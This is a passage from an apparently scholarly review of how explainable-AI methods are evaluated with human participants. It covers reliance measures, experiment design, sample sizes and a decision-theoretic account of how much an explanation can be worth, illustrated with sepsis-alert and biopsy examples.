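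A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had given people so much to take in that they overlooked unusual flats. They tested this on 800 more people by showing some of them a message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who saw the message, the formula made no significant difference. This fits information overload but doesn't prove it, because such a message would help people no matter what had distracted them.

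The experiments show that predicting a model's output and catching its mistakes are separate abilities, so a researcher who cares about mistakes has to include cases the model gets wrong in the test. The participants were lay people, and a doctor may be quicker than they were to notice an unusual patient.

### Predicting the system and making the decision

A prediction test also forces people to study the explanation, which a busy user might ignore. Buçinca and colleagues compared a prediction task with a real decision, using the same simulated software and the same 24 photographs of meals. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether the software would report that fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. In the other, 102 people judged this themselves, most with the software's help.

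The explanation was either four similar meals or a list of ingredients the software had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds, one after the other. The software was right 75% of the time.

| Result | Predicting the software's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted more | Similar meals (58% of people) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
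| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the software erred | 40% with meals, 41% with ingredients | 63% with meals, 48% with ingredients |

The prediction task alone would have suggested that both explanations work equally well and that users would prefer the similar meals. When people made the decision themselves, they preferred the ingredients, but they accepted the software's wrong advice more often when shown the ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people accepted the advice because checking the ingredients was tiring. Participants in the prediction task did rate the ingredients as more demanding than the similar meals.

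Explanations helped overall. People were right 46% of the time without the software, 68% when they saw only its recommendation, and 74% when they also saw an explanation. The software alone was right about 74% of the time too.

People in the prediction task also saw the true fat content, so the two tasks differed in more than attention. We therefore can't be sure why the results diverged, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

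They also had 11 people make the decisions while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, like most people in the prediction task. The group was small, but talking about the explanations may have made people study them more closely. Researchers who want to study both how people think and how they decide should therefore ask about their thinking after the task, or use different participants for each.

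### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in their title or abstract that suggested a test with people, such as "user evaluation". The researchers read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

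This figure is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues counted all the other papers as untested without reading them. Their search looked for words like "human" or "user" just before words like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but "study" wasn't on the list, so a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study" would have counted as untested. The total also includes papers that didn't need such a test, such as those that used explanations to make a scientific discovery that experts could check directly.

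Suh and colleagues point out that the share would be only 7% even if their estimate were too low by a factor of ten. For papers that introduce a method, Nauta and colleagues' figure of one in five is probably more accurate, because they read the papers they counted. By either estimate, most explanation methods reach users without a published test on people.

Many of the existing tests are poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and many used students instead of the pilots or doctors who would use the system. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable. Other researchers designed the method with experts and then didn't test it. This is risky because experts can be very overconfident about methods they helped create, according to earlier work by one of the team.

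### When subjective measures are the right ones

Questionnaires are still useful. An explanation can't help a doctor who refuses to use the system, and her dissatisfaction may be the first sign that she will refuse. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most powerful test of a system may be how easily people can be persuaded to adopt it. In the experiments on flats, people estimated ordinary prices better with any version of the model than without one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore argue that if people are more willing to use simple, clear models, these could improve decisions overall even if their simplicity and clarity don't improve any single estimate. This argument assumes that the model is good. Researchers can test willingness more directly than with a questionnaire by letting people choose whether to use the model.

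Sometimes satisfaction is the goal. The patients in Alam and Mueller's scenario had followed a diet for weeks and got worse, and then learned that the program had been wrong. They didn't have to decide whether the new diagnosis was correct. An explanation was worthwhile if it made the situation easier to accept, and the way to find out whether it did is to ask the patients.

Dignity is another reason to ask. The woman with the shared bank account may want the agency to treat her as someone who is owed reasons, even if they don't change the outcome. A prediction test can't measure whether she felt respected, so the agency has to ask her. But her answer counts in the agency's favour only if the reasons were true. If the agency made them up, a high satisfaction score would be evidence only that she believed them.

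## How is appropriate reliance measured, and how should the experiment be designed?

A person can like an explanation, understand it, and still follow the system when it is wrong. To detect this, researchers have to compare people's decisions with both the system's advice and the correct answers. Asking people how much they rely on the system is a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, questionnaire answers about reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the system's advice.

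Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as a common definition, but adds that the literature doesn't define the term well. The definition leaves out what the person would have decided alone. A doctor who agrees with a correct sepsis alert may have relied on it, or she may have suspected sepsis before seeing it.

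### Eight combinations and three views

To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher can have the doctor decide, show her the advice, and let her decide again. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure reliance and describes three views that label the combinations differently.

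| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
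| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view is based only on the advice and the final decision. A doctor who was wrong before she saw wrong advice therefore counts as over-relying, even though the advice did not change her decision.

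The appropriateness view comes from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). It covers only cases where either the first decision or the advice is right, but not both, because reliance can't be observed when the two agree from the start, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out. Schemmer and colleagues also defend the distinction on ethical grounds, because a doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis after wrong advice is in a different position from one who would have been wrong anyway.

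The dominance view comes from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which studies how strongly a system influences its users. It separates harmful influence (automation bias) from helpful influence (algorithm appreciation). This view has a label for every combination, but some are confusing. For example, a doctor who corrects her own mistake after seeing correct advice is doing what the hospital wants, yet her behavior is labeled "beneficial over-reliance".

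The appropriateness view is the most useful of the three for judging explanations because it shows when advice changed a decision for better or worse. But it misses cases where an explanation could help the doctor correct a mistake that she and the system both made. For example, a list of the readings behind the score might remind her of one that the system doesn't use. Researchers who use this view should therefore also report overall accuracy.

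### The main measures

Schemmer and colleagues define two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of her own mistakes that the person corrects when the advice is right:

relative AI reliance = (first wrong, advice right, final right) / (first wrong, advice right)

Relative self-reliance is the share of her right answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong:

relative self-reliance = (first right, advice wrong, final right) / (first right, advice wrong)

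Each bracket stands for a number of cases. Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew whether to follow the system's advice would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will achieve this score in practice, because some system errors have no pattern a person could recognise.

Weight of advice is for estimates on a scale, such as a probability or a price. It measures how far the person moves towards the advice:

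weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of sepsis at 20%, the system puts it at 70%, and she revises her estimate to 45%. She has moved 25 of the 50 points toward the system's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The formula follows *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026). Raees and Papangelis invert the fraction in their appendix, which would give 2 in this example.

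Weight of advice doesn't show whether a person was right to change their estimate, so researchers have to calculate it separately for good and bad advice. It also doesn't show the direction of the change. A doctor who responded to the system's 70% by lowering her estimate from 20% to 10% would score 0.2, as if the system had slightly persuaded her.

Simpler measures count how often the final decision matches the advice, or how often people switch to it, whether or not the advice is correct. Matches can also be common when the advice has little effect. In four studies of medical diagnosis, Campagner and colleagues found that clinicians and systems agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the systems' influence on the quality of decisions varied widely.

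### A worked example

Suppose doctors judge whether each of 100 patients has sepsis, see the system's advice, and then decide again. The doctors' first decision and the advice are both right for 60 patients. Only the system is right for 20, only the doctors are right for 10, and neither is right for 10. The doctors alone get 70 right, and the system alone gets 80. Some doctors see only the advice, and others also see an explanation. No doctor changes a decision that the system agrees with.

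| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Own mistakes corrected | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right answers kept against wrong advice | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 78% |
| Over-reliance (traditional view) | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Under-reliance (traditional view) | 8 of 80 | 4 of 80 |

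With explanations, accuracy rises by two points, but the doctors' resistance to wrong advice halves. A researcher who measured only accuracy would miss this and report that the explanations helped. The drop also looks minor on the traditional view, where over-reliance rises only from 80% to 90%. That figure includes the 10 patients whom the doctors and the system both got wrong, and the explanations made no difference to them.

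The two ratios also show why accuracy rose. Without explanations, the doctors followed the system in 60% of the disagreements where it was right and 60% of those where it was wrong. With explanations, both figures were 80%. The explanations made the doctors follow the system more often, but no better at telling good advice from bad. Following it more often raised accuracy because the system was right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. Doctors who ignored the explanations and always followed the advice would have scored 80%.

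In general, the doctors can distinguish right advice from wrong only if the two ratios total more than 1. With a relative AI reliance of 0.80, they would have to keep more than 4 of the 10 right answers to do better than the system. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for this result, in which person and system together do better than either alone.

A high score on one ratio can therefore mislead. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people without explanations kept 72% of their right answers when given wrong advice, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same people corrected only 30% of their mistakes when the advice was right. Since they followed right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time, they seem to have been sticking to their own answers more than telling right advice from wrong.

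Real experiments have found trade-offs like the one in the example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions did, and lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the opposite pattern for explanations shown with confidence scores. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points but increased agreement with right and wrong advice by similar amounts.

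### Objections to counting right and wrong reliance

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition leads to contradictions. In the example, the doctors do worse than the system, which suggests that they should follow it more. But by the usual definition, they over-rely on the system in most of the cases where it is wrong, which suggests that they should follow it less.

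Their solution is to define reliance as the probability that a person follows the advice when it differs from her own answer. In the example, this is 60% without explanations and 80% with them. She over-relies if she follows the advice more often than would give the best expected result, and under-relies if she follows it less often. A separate measure covers whether she follows it in the right cases. Under this definition, a doctor isn't over-reliant just because she once followed well-founded advice that turned out wrong.

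Guo and colleagues also point out that counting errors treats a close call the same as a clear one. In the example, explanations corrected four more mistakes and caused two more. If the four were unnecessary courses of antibiotics and the two were missed cases of sepsis, the hospital might prefer the doctors without explanations, despite their lower accuracy. Researchers can account for this by deciding, before the experiment starts, how heavily to weight each kind of error.

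Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, similarly argue for reporting reliance and accuracy together. Two explanations can raise accuracy equally even though one makes people override the system more and the other less. A hospital buying one of them couldn't tell from the accuracy figures alone which effect it would have.

### What measures do researchers use?

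Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018. From 729 results, they kept 22 studies that used behaviour to measure appropriate reliance. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 under-reliance, so at least five studies reported over-reliance without under-reliance.

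Different measures can also share a name. The formula for over-reliance in the review's appendix divides the number of right decisions that people changed to wrong ones by the number of all initial disagreements. In the worked example, that formula would give 6 of 30, or 20%, instead of the traditional view's 80%.

Raees and Papangelis found that methods of improving reliance had mixed effects. They classified seven results as positive, five as negative and six as showing no clear effect. Making people think before they accept advice tended to help, while explanations based on features or examples mostly made no difference. These counts are only a rough guide, because the studies used different measures and tasks and a single researcher did the coding. The negative group also includes task difficulty, which is a condition of the experiment and not a method of improving reliance.

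### Choosing the comparison groups

An experiment on explanations needs a prediction-only condition, in which people see the advice without an explanation. If a hospital compared doctors who had the alert and its explanation with doctors who had neither, it couldn't tell which of the two had made the difference. A full design has four groups:

- No system, to measure how well people decide alone.
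- Prediction only, to measure what the advice adds.
- Prediction with a placebo explanation, to measure the effect of showing any explanation at all.
- Prediction with the real explanation, to measure what its content adds.

Placebo groups are rare but valuable. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. One group saw the system's prediction with a random heatmap over the words. They were more accurate and accepted the advice more often than people who saw only the prediction, but less so than people who saw a real heatmap. Without this comparison, Lai and Tan would have credited the real heatmap with the whole improvement. The system was consistently better than the people, so anything that made them follow it more would have raised their accuracy.

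The group that performed best in that experiment saw the prediction and a statement of the system's accuracy. A hospital should consider adding this as a fifth condition, because a single sentence takes less work to add than an explanation method and is easier to read.

A placebo explanation is hard to design for experts. If the sepsis alert listed three random readings, a doctor would notice that some of them were normal and might distrust the system. That would make the placebo harmful, and the real explanation would look better by comparison. A general statement that the software has analysed the patient's vital signs would be safer, if it is about the same length as the real explanation. This comparison should be run in a simulation, because nobody should test placebos on decisions about actual patients.

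Each participant should usually be in only one group, because a doctor who has seen twenty explanations may remember what information the system uses and apply that knowledge in a later round that shows only predictions.

### Choosing cases, people and pay

Relative self-reliance is calculated only from cases where the advice is wrong and the person's first decision is right. These cases are rare when the system is good. If the sepsis alert were right for 95% of patients, it would be wrong for only five in 100, and the doctors' first decisions would also be wrong for some of those five.

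Participants must also be able to catch the system's wrong answers. As Schemmer and colleagues note, if all the errors were random, the best policy would be to follow either the person or the system, whichever was more accurate on average, and no explanation could improve on it. An experiment can create this situation by accident, for example by showing a doctor only the readings that the system used. On the ward, she could also ask whether the patient had just climbed the stairs.

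Experts have the knowledge to make such corrections, yet 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices. Crowd workers, who do short tasks online for pay, are easier to recruit, and the studies had about 309 participants on average. Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for some tasks, such as judging hotel reviews, which ordinary people read. But participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment identified fake reviews correctly only about 55% of the time before they saw any advice. When people are close to guessing, keeping a right answer is mostly luck, so their relative self-reliance is weak evidence of how a specialist would behave. Specialists are difficult to recruit, but Campagner and colleagues' four studies included 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions.

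Participants also need a reason to make an effort. Schemmer and colleagues paid a base of €5.83 and 12 cents for each correct decision. With 16 decisions, a perfect score was worth €1.92, and a participant who guessed could expect half of that. Raees and Papangelis note that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more to them. The payment should also reflect how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed case of sepsis costs participants no more than a false alarm, they have no reason to be as cautious as a doctor.

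Most studies cover a single session, but a doctor on a ward may see hundreds of alerts, learn which ones to ignore, and stop reading the explanations after a week. Raees and Papangelis identify the lack of longer studies as a gap, along with the possibility that people lose skills by relying on a system. An experiment could run over several weeks, compare reliance at the start and the end, and finish with some cases without the system to see whether the doctors' own judgement had changed. Feedback should be as slow and incomplete as it is in practice, because participants who learn the correct answer after every case will discover the system's weaknesses much faster than a real user could.

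### How many people are needed?

Decisions by the same person are correlated, because some doctors accept almost any advice and others resist it. Ten decisions by one doctor therefore provide less information than one decision from each of ten doctors. A researcher who treats all decisions as independent will recruit too few people.

Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in relative self-reliance from 0.40 to 0.30. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one if it is real. The number of people in each group is approximately

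n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / [m(p₁ − p₂)²]

Here p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.30. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, for a 5% significance level and 80% power respectively. Each person sees m relevant cases, and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. If ρ were 0, the term 1 + (m − 1)ρ would be 1, and the hospital would need about 353 relevant decisions in each group.

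Schemmer and colleagues' results imply a ρ of roughly 0.2. Their standard errors were about 3 percentage points with about 100 people in each group, so individual scores had a standard deviation of about 30 points. Each person had 8 reviews with wrong advice, and about 4 of these would have been relevant because the person was right at first. The standard errors are rounded, so the true ρ could be much lower or higher.

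In the worked example, one case in ten was relevant to relative self-reliance. With ρ at 0.2, the hospital would need the following numbers:

| Cases per person | Relevant cases (m) | People per group if decisions were independent | People per group with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 177 | 212 |
| 40 | 4 | 89 | 142 |
| 100 | 10 | 36 | 99 |

If the hospital recruited 36 doctors for each group and gave them 100 cases each, its chance of detecting the fall would be about 40% instead of 80%. Adding cases also brings diminishing returns, since going from 20 to 100 cases per doctor means five times the work for each doctor but only halves the number of doctors needed.

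Decisions about the same patient are related too. If every doctor sees the same two wrong alerts, and one is obviously wrong, the result depends heavily on those two patients, and recruiting more doctors won't fix this. The hospital should draw each doctor's cases from a larger pool and use a statistical model that allows for differences among doctors and among patients. The calculation above covers only the doctors, so its numbers are minimums.

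### Does a high error rate distort the result?

Researchers can reduce these numbers by including more wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues' system was right for 86% of reviews, but they selected the reviews so that participants saw right and wrong advice equally often. With 16 reviews, they got about as many relevant cases per person as the hospital in the example would get with 40 patients.

The selection of cases can determine whether an explanation seems helpful, useless or harmful, even when people behave the same way. Suppose the doctors in the worked example behave exactly as before, but the researcher selects patients so that only the system is right for 15 and only the doctors are right for 15. Explanations then make no difference to accuracy, because the extra corrections and the extra mistakes cancel out. If only the system is right for 10 patients and only the doctors are right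 for 20, explanations lower accuracy by two points. A researcher can correct for this by calculating the two ratios from the selected cases and weighting them by how often each kind of case occurs in practice.

Weighting can't correct for changes in behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people quickly came to over-rely on a system that performed well and under-relied on one that performed badly. If participants notice that half the advice is wrong, they will probably become more suspicious than they would be on a ward, and the experiment will overstate their resistance to wrong advice. The ranking of designs can also change with the system's performance. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), a system that offered analysis without recommending an answer reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, but only when the system performed poorly.

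Including extra errors is still reasonable in an early comparison of explanations, when the aim is to see whether people can catch mistakes at all. Before a hospital relies on the result, some participants should see errors at the natural rate, with a long run of correct advice before the first wrong answer. This is expensive, but it matches the conditions in which doctors will have to catch errors.

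### Does a forced first decision distort the result?

Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance requires a first decision made without the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review recorded one. Schoeffer and colleagues object that in many workplaces the advice is on the screen from the start, so nobody decides alone first. They also object that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it, which would lower relative AI reliance and raise relative self-reliance.

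Asking people to decide before they see the model's prediction may also make them think harder about the case. If so, the prediction-only group improves too, which leaves less room for the explanation to improve decisions. In the experiments on flat prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting its mistakes, but not when they had estimated the prices first.

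Fogliato and colleagues found more reassuring evidence when they had people predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some people saw the system's recommendation with the question, and others made their own prediction before seeing it. The two groups showed no clear difference in accuracy or error rates, though Guo and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, question how similar the two conditions were. The form of the question mattered more than the timing of the recommendation, since people did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no. Cabitza and Campagner compared several ways of combining clinicians and systems in four diagnostic tasks and found that none was best for all four.

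The effect of deciding before seeing the advice therefore seems to depend on the task, so the safest choice is to copy the order people will follow in practice. If doctors will see the alert as soon as they open a patient's record, the main groups in the experiment should too. The researcher can still measure how often doctors follow right advice and reject wrong advice, and can use a group without the system to measure how difficult each case is. A smaller group that decides first can show how often the advice changes a doctor's mind.

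## How much could an explanation improve a decision at best?

A gain of two percentage points in doctors' accuracy from explanations would be poor if twenty points were available, but good if only three were. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman lists several possible reasons for a disappointing result: the explanation may have failed, the task may have been too easy or too hard, or the participants may have assumed a different scoring method than the researchers used.

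In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) calculate how well anyone could have decided with the available information, which makes Buchholz's "goal" precise enough to quantify.

### The decision task and the ideal agent

A decision task has four parts:

- States: what may be true. The patient has sepsis or she doesn't.
- Actions: what the doctor can do. She can give antibiotics or wait.
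- Utility: a score u(a, s) for each action a in each state s.
- Prior: how common each state is.

A signal is whatever the decision-maker sees before acting, here the patient's readings, the model's output and the explanation. The ideal agent knows exactly how often each signal occurs with each state. When she sees a signal v, she works out the probability of each state and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Her average score is

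R(V) = average over v of [ maxₐ E(u(a, s) | v) ]

Without any signal, she has to take the same action for everyone, and scores

R(∅) = maxₐ E(u(a, s))

No real doctor who sees the same signal can average more than R(V). The difference R(V) − R(∅) is the value of the signal.

### Why explanations add nothing for the ideal agent

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the input and the output doesn't raise this ceiling. If X is the input, Ŷ the output and Z the explanation, their Proposition 1 states that

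R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The sepsis alert with three yes-or-no readings shows why. The readings have eight possible combinations, and the ideal agent already knows what share of patients with each combination have sepsis. Suppose 60% of patients with a fever, a fast pulse and a normal white cell count have it. She then learns that fever contributed 0.5 to the score. Every patient with this combination gets the same attribution, so the share is still 60% and her best action doesn't change.

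The general proof uses a theorem by David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the state, the signal they produce can't be worth more than the original in any decision. Anyone who has the input and the output can produce the explanation by running the explanation method, so adding the explanation can't increase the value. Leaving it out can't increase the value either, so the value is the same with or without it. The proof assumes that a method always gives the same explanation for the same input and output, but LIME's random sampling doesn't add value either, because the random draws have nothing to do with whether the patient is ill.

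For the same reason, the model's output is worthless to an ideal agent who has everything the model used. Anyone who expects advice or explanations to help therefore assumes that people don't extract everything from the input. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Some people take in the input imperfectly. For example, a radiologist might overlook a faint shadow, and a heatmap might direct her to it. Others have the right information but choose badly, perhaps because they are short of time. They might compare the explanation with their own view of the case to judge whether the advice is correct. Someone who knows nothing about either sepsis or the software can't make that comparison and would need more direct information, such as the probability that this piece of advice is right.

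Proposition 1 applies only to people who have the input. Anne, the loan applicant with the transposed digits, has never seen the figures the bank's software processed, so a list of them would give her new information even if she reasoned perfectly.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities. In the table, H stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, and B for people's own average score.

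| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(∅) | What the ideal agent gains from the input |
| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(H) | What the input contains that people's decisions don't yet reflect |
| Behavioural value | B(with explanation) − B(without) | What real people gain from the explanation |

The theoretic value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. A researcher can estimate it before recruiting participants, and should look for another task if the value is small.

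R(H) is the score of an ideal agent who sees only people's decisions and knows how often such decisions are right. It can differ from the people's own score. If doctors treated exactly the patients who didn't have sepsis, they would get every decision wrong, but the ideal agent would reverse each one and score perfectly. The human-complementary value therefore measures the information missing from people's decisions but not the harm people do by using information badly.

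*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies a similar idea to the model itself, pointing out that making a model more accurate does little for an expert if the model only gets better at what she already knows.

Doctors may also have information that isn't in the model's inputs, such as that the patient has just climbed the stairs. To check for this, Guo and colleagues test whether the ideal agent does better with both the model's inputs and the doctors' decisions than with the inputs alone. If so, the ceiling has to be calculated using both.

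Explanations can be compared by splitting the theoretic value into two parts. The independent part, R(Z) − R(∅), is what the ideal agent would gain from the explanation without the input. The contextual part, R(X) − R(Z), is the remaining gain, which a person can get only by going back to the input.

### The biopsy example

A doctor looks at a chest X-ray and decides whether to order a biopsy, which is an invasive test. Guo and colleagues score her decision like this:

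| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 |
| No biopsy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the probability of disease is q, ordering a biopsy has an expected score of q and not ordering one scores 0.5. The ideal agent therefore orders a biopsy when q is above 0.5. Without the X-ray, she can always score 0.5 by never ordering a biopsy, which is her best choice unless more than half of all patients have the disease.

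The researchers used the MIMIC collections of hospital records and X-rays to estimate that the input would raise her score by about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline. For example, she would gain this much if the X-rays showed that 30% of patients had a 90% chance of disease and the other 70% had a 10% chance. She would order biopsies for only the 30%, and her average score would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. Without the X-rays, she would know only that 34% of patients have the disease, so she would order no biopsies and score 0.50.

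The percentage means less than the gain itself. If we added 0.5 to every score in the table, the best decisions and the gain would stay the same, but the baseline would double, so the gain would be only 12% of the baseline.

Guo and colleagues also compared four kinds of explanation. A similar patient's case, with either the same or a different predicted diagnosis, had more independent value than LIME or SHAP. But all four had much less of it than the X-ray, so a doctor would still need to study the image to get most of the gain.

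The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the simulated human decisions reflected almost none of the available information. No doctor took part. The decisions came from a set of rules applied to radiologists' reports, and the "disease" was heart dysfunction inferred from blood tests. The example demonstrates the calculation and isn't evidence about radiologists.

### Two experiments re-analysed

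Guo and colleagues then applied the framework to two experiments with real participants. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people tried to pick out fake hotel reviews. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Utility here is accuracy, so a value of 0.10 means ten percentage points of accuracy.

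| Task | Explanation | Behavioural value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Fake reviews | Similar examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Fake reviews | Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0.00 to 0.01 | All include or touch zero |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 | One entirely below zero |

The framework offers a reason for the difference. On fake reviews, people's decisions without explanations reflected only about a fifth of the theoretic value, and the real heatmaps and the examples contained between 26% and 39% of what was missing. On book and beer reviews, apart from one kind of explanation for books, the explanations contained almost nothing that people's decisions lacked. Guo and colleagues conclude that applying the framework before the study would have predicted the poor result.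 Researchers could first test people without explanations, then choose explanations that supply the information those people miss.

This prediction came after the results were known, and it covers only two experiments. It also fits poorly with Proposition 1, which implies that explanations help mainly by getting people to use the input better. An explanation can do that with little information of its own. For example, Guo and colleagues mention a statement of the model's overall accuracy, which is the same for every case and so can't distinguish one from another, but might help people decide when to trust their own knowledge. A low independent value is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that an explanation will fail.

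### What the random heatmaps imply

The random heatmaps, which served as a placebo, produced 70% of the real heatmaps' gain. The two confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the content of the real heatmaps may have made little or no difference to accuracy.

A short calculation suggests what happened. The model was right about 87% of the reviews, and people without any help were right about 51%. Suppose a person follows the model on a share t of the reviews, and does so equally often whether it is right or wrong. Then

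accuracy = 0.87t + 0.13(1 − t)

Lai and Tan found that people followed the model on 73.4% of reviews with random heatmaps and 78.7% with real ones. For these rates, the formula gives accuracies of 67% and 71%, close to the actual figures of about 69% and 72.5%. Following the model more often therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the 61.9% that people achieved with the prediction alone. If they had always followed the model, their accuracy would have been 87%.

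When Lai and Tan falsely told people that the model was right only about half the time, those people still did significantly better than people who saw the prediction without an accuracy figure. The improvement disappeared when Lai and Tan added that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

People decided better with the heatmaps, which had a behavioural value of 0.10. After subtracting the effect of the placebo, only 0.03 of that is attributable to the heatmaps' content.

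### Aiming explanations at what people miss

People can leave a lot of information unused even when they have the model's predictions. In an experiment re-analysed in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), the predictions contained about 65% of the possible information value. People's decisions contained about 15% without the predictions and only 30% with them. The model relied more on whether a face flickered, while people relied more on whether the person had dark skin.

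A later version of that work, *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making*, adapts SHAP to highlight information that people's decisions lack. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains a language model to point out such information in text. Both methods choose what to show based on what people are missing, whereas an ordinary attribution is based on the model.

More information doesn't help if people can't use it. Guo and colleagues tested this with an audit in which a judge had to decide whether a network had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations described the network's most important internal features. Three features contained nearly all the theoretical value, but they raised the judge's accuracy by only 0.02, and five raised it by 0.04. A gap like this suggests that training the judge would help more than adding to the explanation. The judge here, though, was a language model standing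 in for a person.

### When is a decision an error?

It is unfair to compare people with an ideal agent who knew more than they did. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call decisions flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best ones. Participants need to know the possible states and actions and how the researchers will score their answers. They also need either the probability of each state or enough information to work it out, such as how common each state is and how reliable the signals are.

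Researchers should then judge each decision by the information available at the time. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gave an 80% chance of rain has decided well even if it stays dry.

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants see a model's prediction of whether each of 20 flights will be delayed, and lose 50 cents for each wrong decision. They know that the model is 80% accurate and see its confidence in each prediction, but not how often flights are delayed or whether the confidence figure takes account of which outcome the model predicted. People who also see feature attributions follow wrong advice more often, and the experimenters report this as over-reliance. But even an ideal agent couldn't have worked out when to follow the advice from the information given. The experimenters could fix this by stating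 the probability that each prediction is correct, given both the flight's details and what the model predicted.

Participants who have what they need may still score poorly for any of four reasons: they start from the wrong base rate, misread the display, change their minds too much or too little, or choose badly given what they believe. Separating these would show what an explanation has to fix. A heatmap might help a doctor who misreads X-rays, but not one who underestimates how common the disease is.

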